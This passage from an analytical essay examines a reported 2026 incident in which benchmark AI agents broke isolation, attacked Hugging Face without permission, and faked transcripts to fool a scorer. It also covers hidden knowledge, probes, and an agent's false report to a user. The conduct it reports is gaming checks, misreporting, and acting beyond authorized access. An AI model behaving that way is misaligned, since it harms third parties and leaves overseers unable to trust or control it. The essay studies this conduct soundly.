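In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through one specified weakness and bring back some data, the *flag*, as proof. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research later studied roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the attack in terms of the agents' motives.

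METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the required way, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they held back because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag.

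The belief was false, because OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. An observer who knew only the facts about the scorer would have expected the agents to submit their flags and stop. Once we credit them with the false belief, much of what they did makes sense. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags, described those who had already looked as "poisoned", and tried to falsify their own transcripts. Davidson thought we need the notion of belief to explain this kind of error.

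The figures for individual motives are less certain. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records. The first motive was the main one for around 60% and the second for roughly 30%, though METR thought the two were often hard to tell apart.

AI agents did this sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to inspect it closely. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One attacker had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis was too charitable, failing to say plainly that this was deceptive.

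At least 20% of the agents expressed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. The fakes that METR found were small tests, such as one in which a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". When agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. If a scorer has no beliefs, nobody can deceive it in the full sense, just as a driver can't deceive a parking meter with a foreign coin, but an agent that tries to fool it still intends to obtain a false verdict.

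Judging by their reasoning, the agents also knew they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Only three to six transcripts contained any thought of alerting a human. This silence isn't in itself concealment, because someone can fail to report something without intending to hide it.

A commenter on a republished Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators suggests a simpler reading, in which the system was trying very hard to complete its task and hiding information was a useful way to do that. This reading still explains the attack by a goal and what the agents took to be a way to achieve it. The disagreement is over how many separate desires we need to attribute, and the agents' willingness to ruin their own chances in order to help other agents suggests that we need more than one.

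Some of the sceptics' complaints don't apply to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody wrote a scenario in which the agents would break in, and the investigators counted what happened. But there was no control group, and the impossible tasks encouraged cheating. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Such behaviour is therefore hard to dismiss as a single anecdote, though a count of incidents doesn't show how often agents behave well in the same circumstances.

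### Knowledge that never shows

In all these cases, what the agents knew affected what they did. Some people worry about a model that conceals its knowledge so well that only a probe could detect it.

Concealing knowledge usually leaves evidence, because a person has to keep track of what she is hiding. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right. If she gets only 2 right, she almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. A more careful concealer would aim for 25, and her score would look like guessing. But she would still answer differently if she had no reason to hide what she knows, so her knowledge affects how she would behave in that situation, even if it never arises.

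Suppose a probe finds a fact in a model's activations, but the model wouldn't act on it in any circumstances. An interpretivist will say that the model doesn't know the fact, although its activations carry the information. Most representationalists should agree if the state carrying the information has no effects, since they require a belief to have the right causal role. They could disagree if the state has effects inside the network that always cancel out. One part of the network might make the model more likely to admit the fact, while another makes it less likely by the same amount. A representationalist could then say that the model knows the fact and conceals it.

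The interpretivist is more entitled to use the word "conceals". To conceal something is to withhold it for a reason, and someone who does that would behave differently if the reason no longer applied. If nothing would change what the model does, it isn't withholding the fact for a reason, and so it isn't concealing it.

### One false report, judged in two ways

Suppose researchers run a probe on Ines's agent, and the probe classifies "I compared both prices" as false while the agent is writing that sentence to Ines.

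A representationalist would look for an internal state that represents the failed web page, then suppress that state. If this changes how the agent handles the second station, the agent was using the information. To show that the agent intended to mislead, she would look for another state that represents Ines as satisfied and helps produce the false sentence.

An interpretivist would look at what the agent does about the failure. It might quietly try the page again after sending the report, or admit the problem once Ines says a partial comparison is fine. Either would make sense if it knew about the failure. But if it gives 1.79 euros as the second station's price and plans a month's budget around that figure, it has probably mistaken an invented price for a real one, whatever the probe indicates.

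The two methods should usually lead to the same verdict, because an internal state that guides conduct will show in conduct under some conditions. Both philosophers should advise Ines to read the log before she relies on the report, and advise the developer against training the agent to pass the probe, since this might teach the network to store the information where the probe can't detect it.

The representationalist and the interpretivist may differ about when a repair is complete. Suppose the developer rewards accurate reports until the agent passes every test, but the state that used to produce false reports is still active. The representationalist has a reason to delay the release until she knows what that state is doing. The interpretivist doesn't object to the state itself, but he can't test every circumstance, and examining the state may help him find the ones he has missed, such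 as tasks where nobody keeps a log. He should therefore delay the release too, at least until he has tested those.
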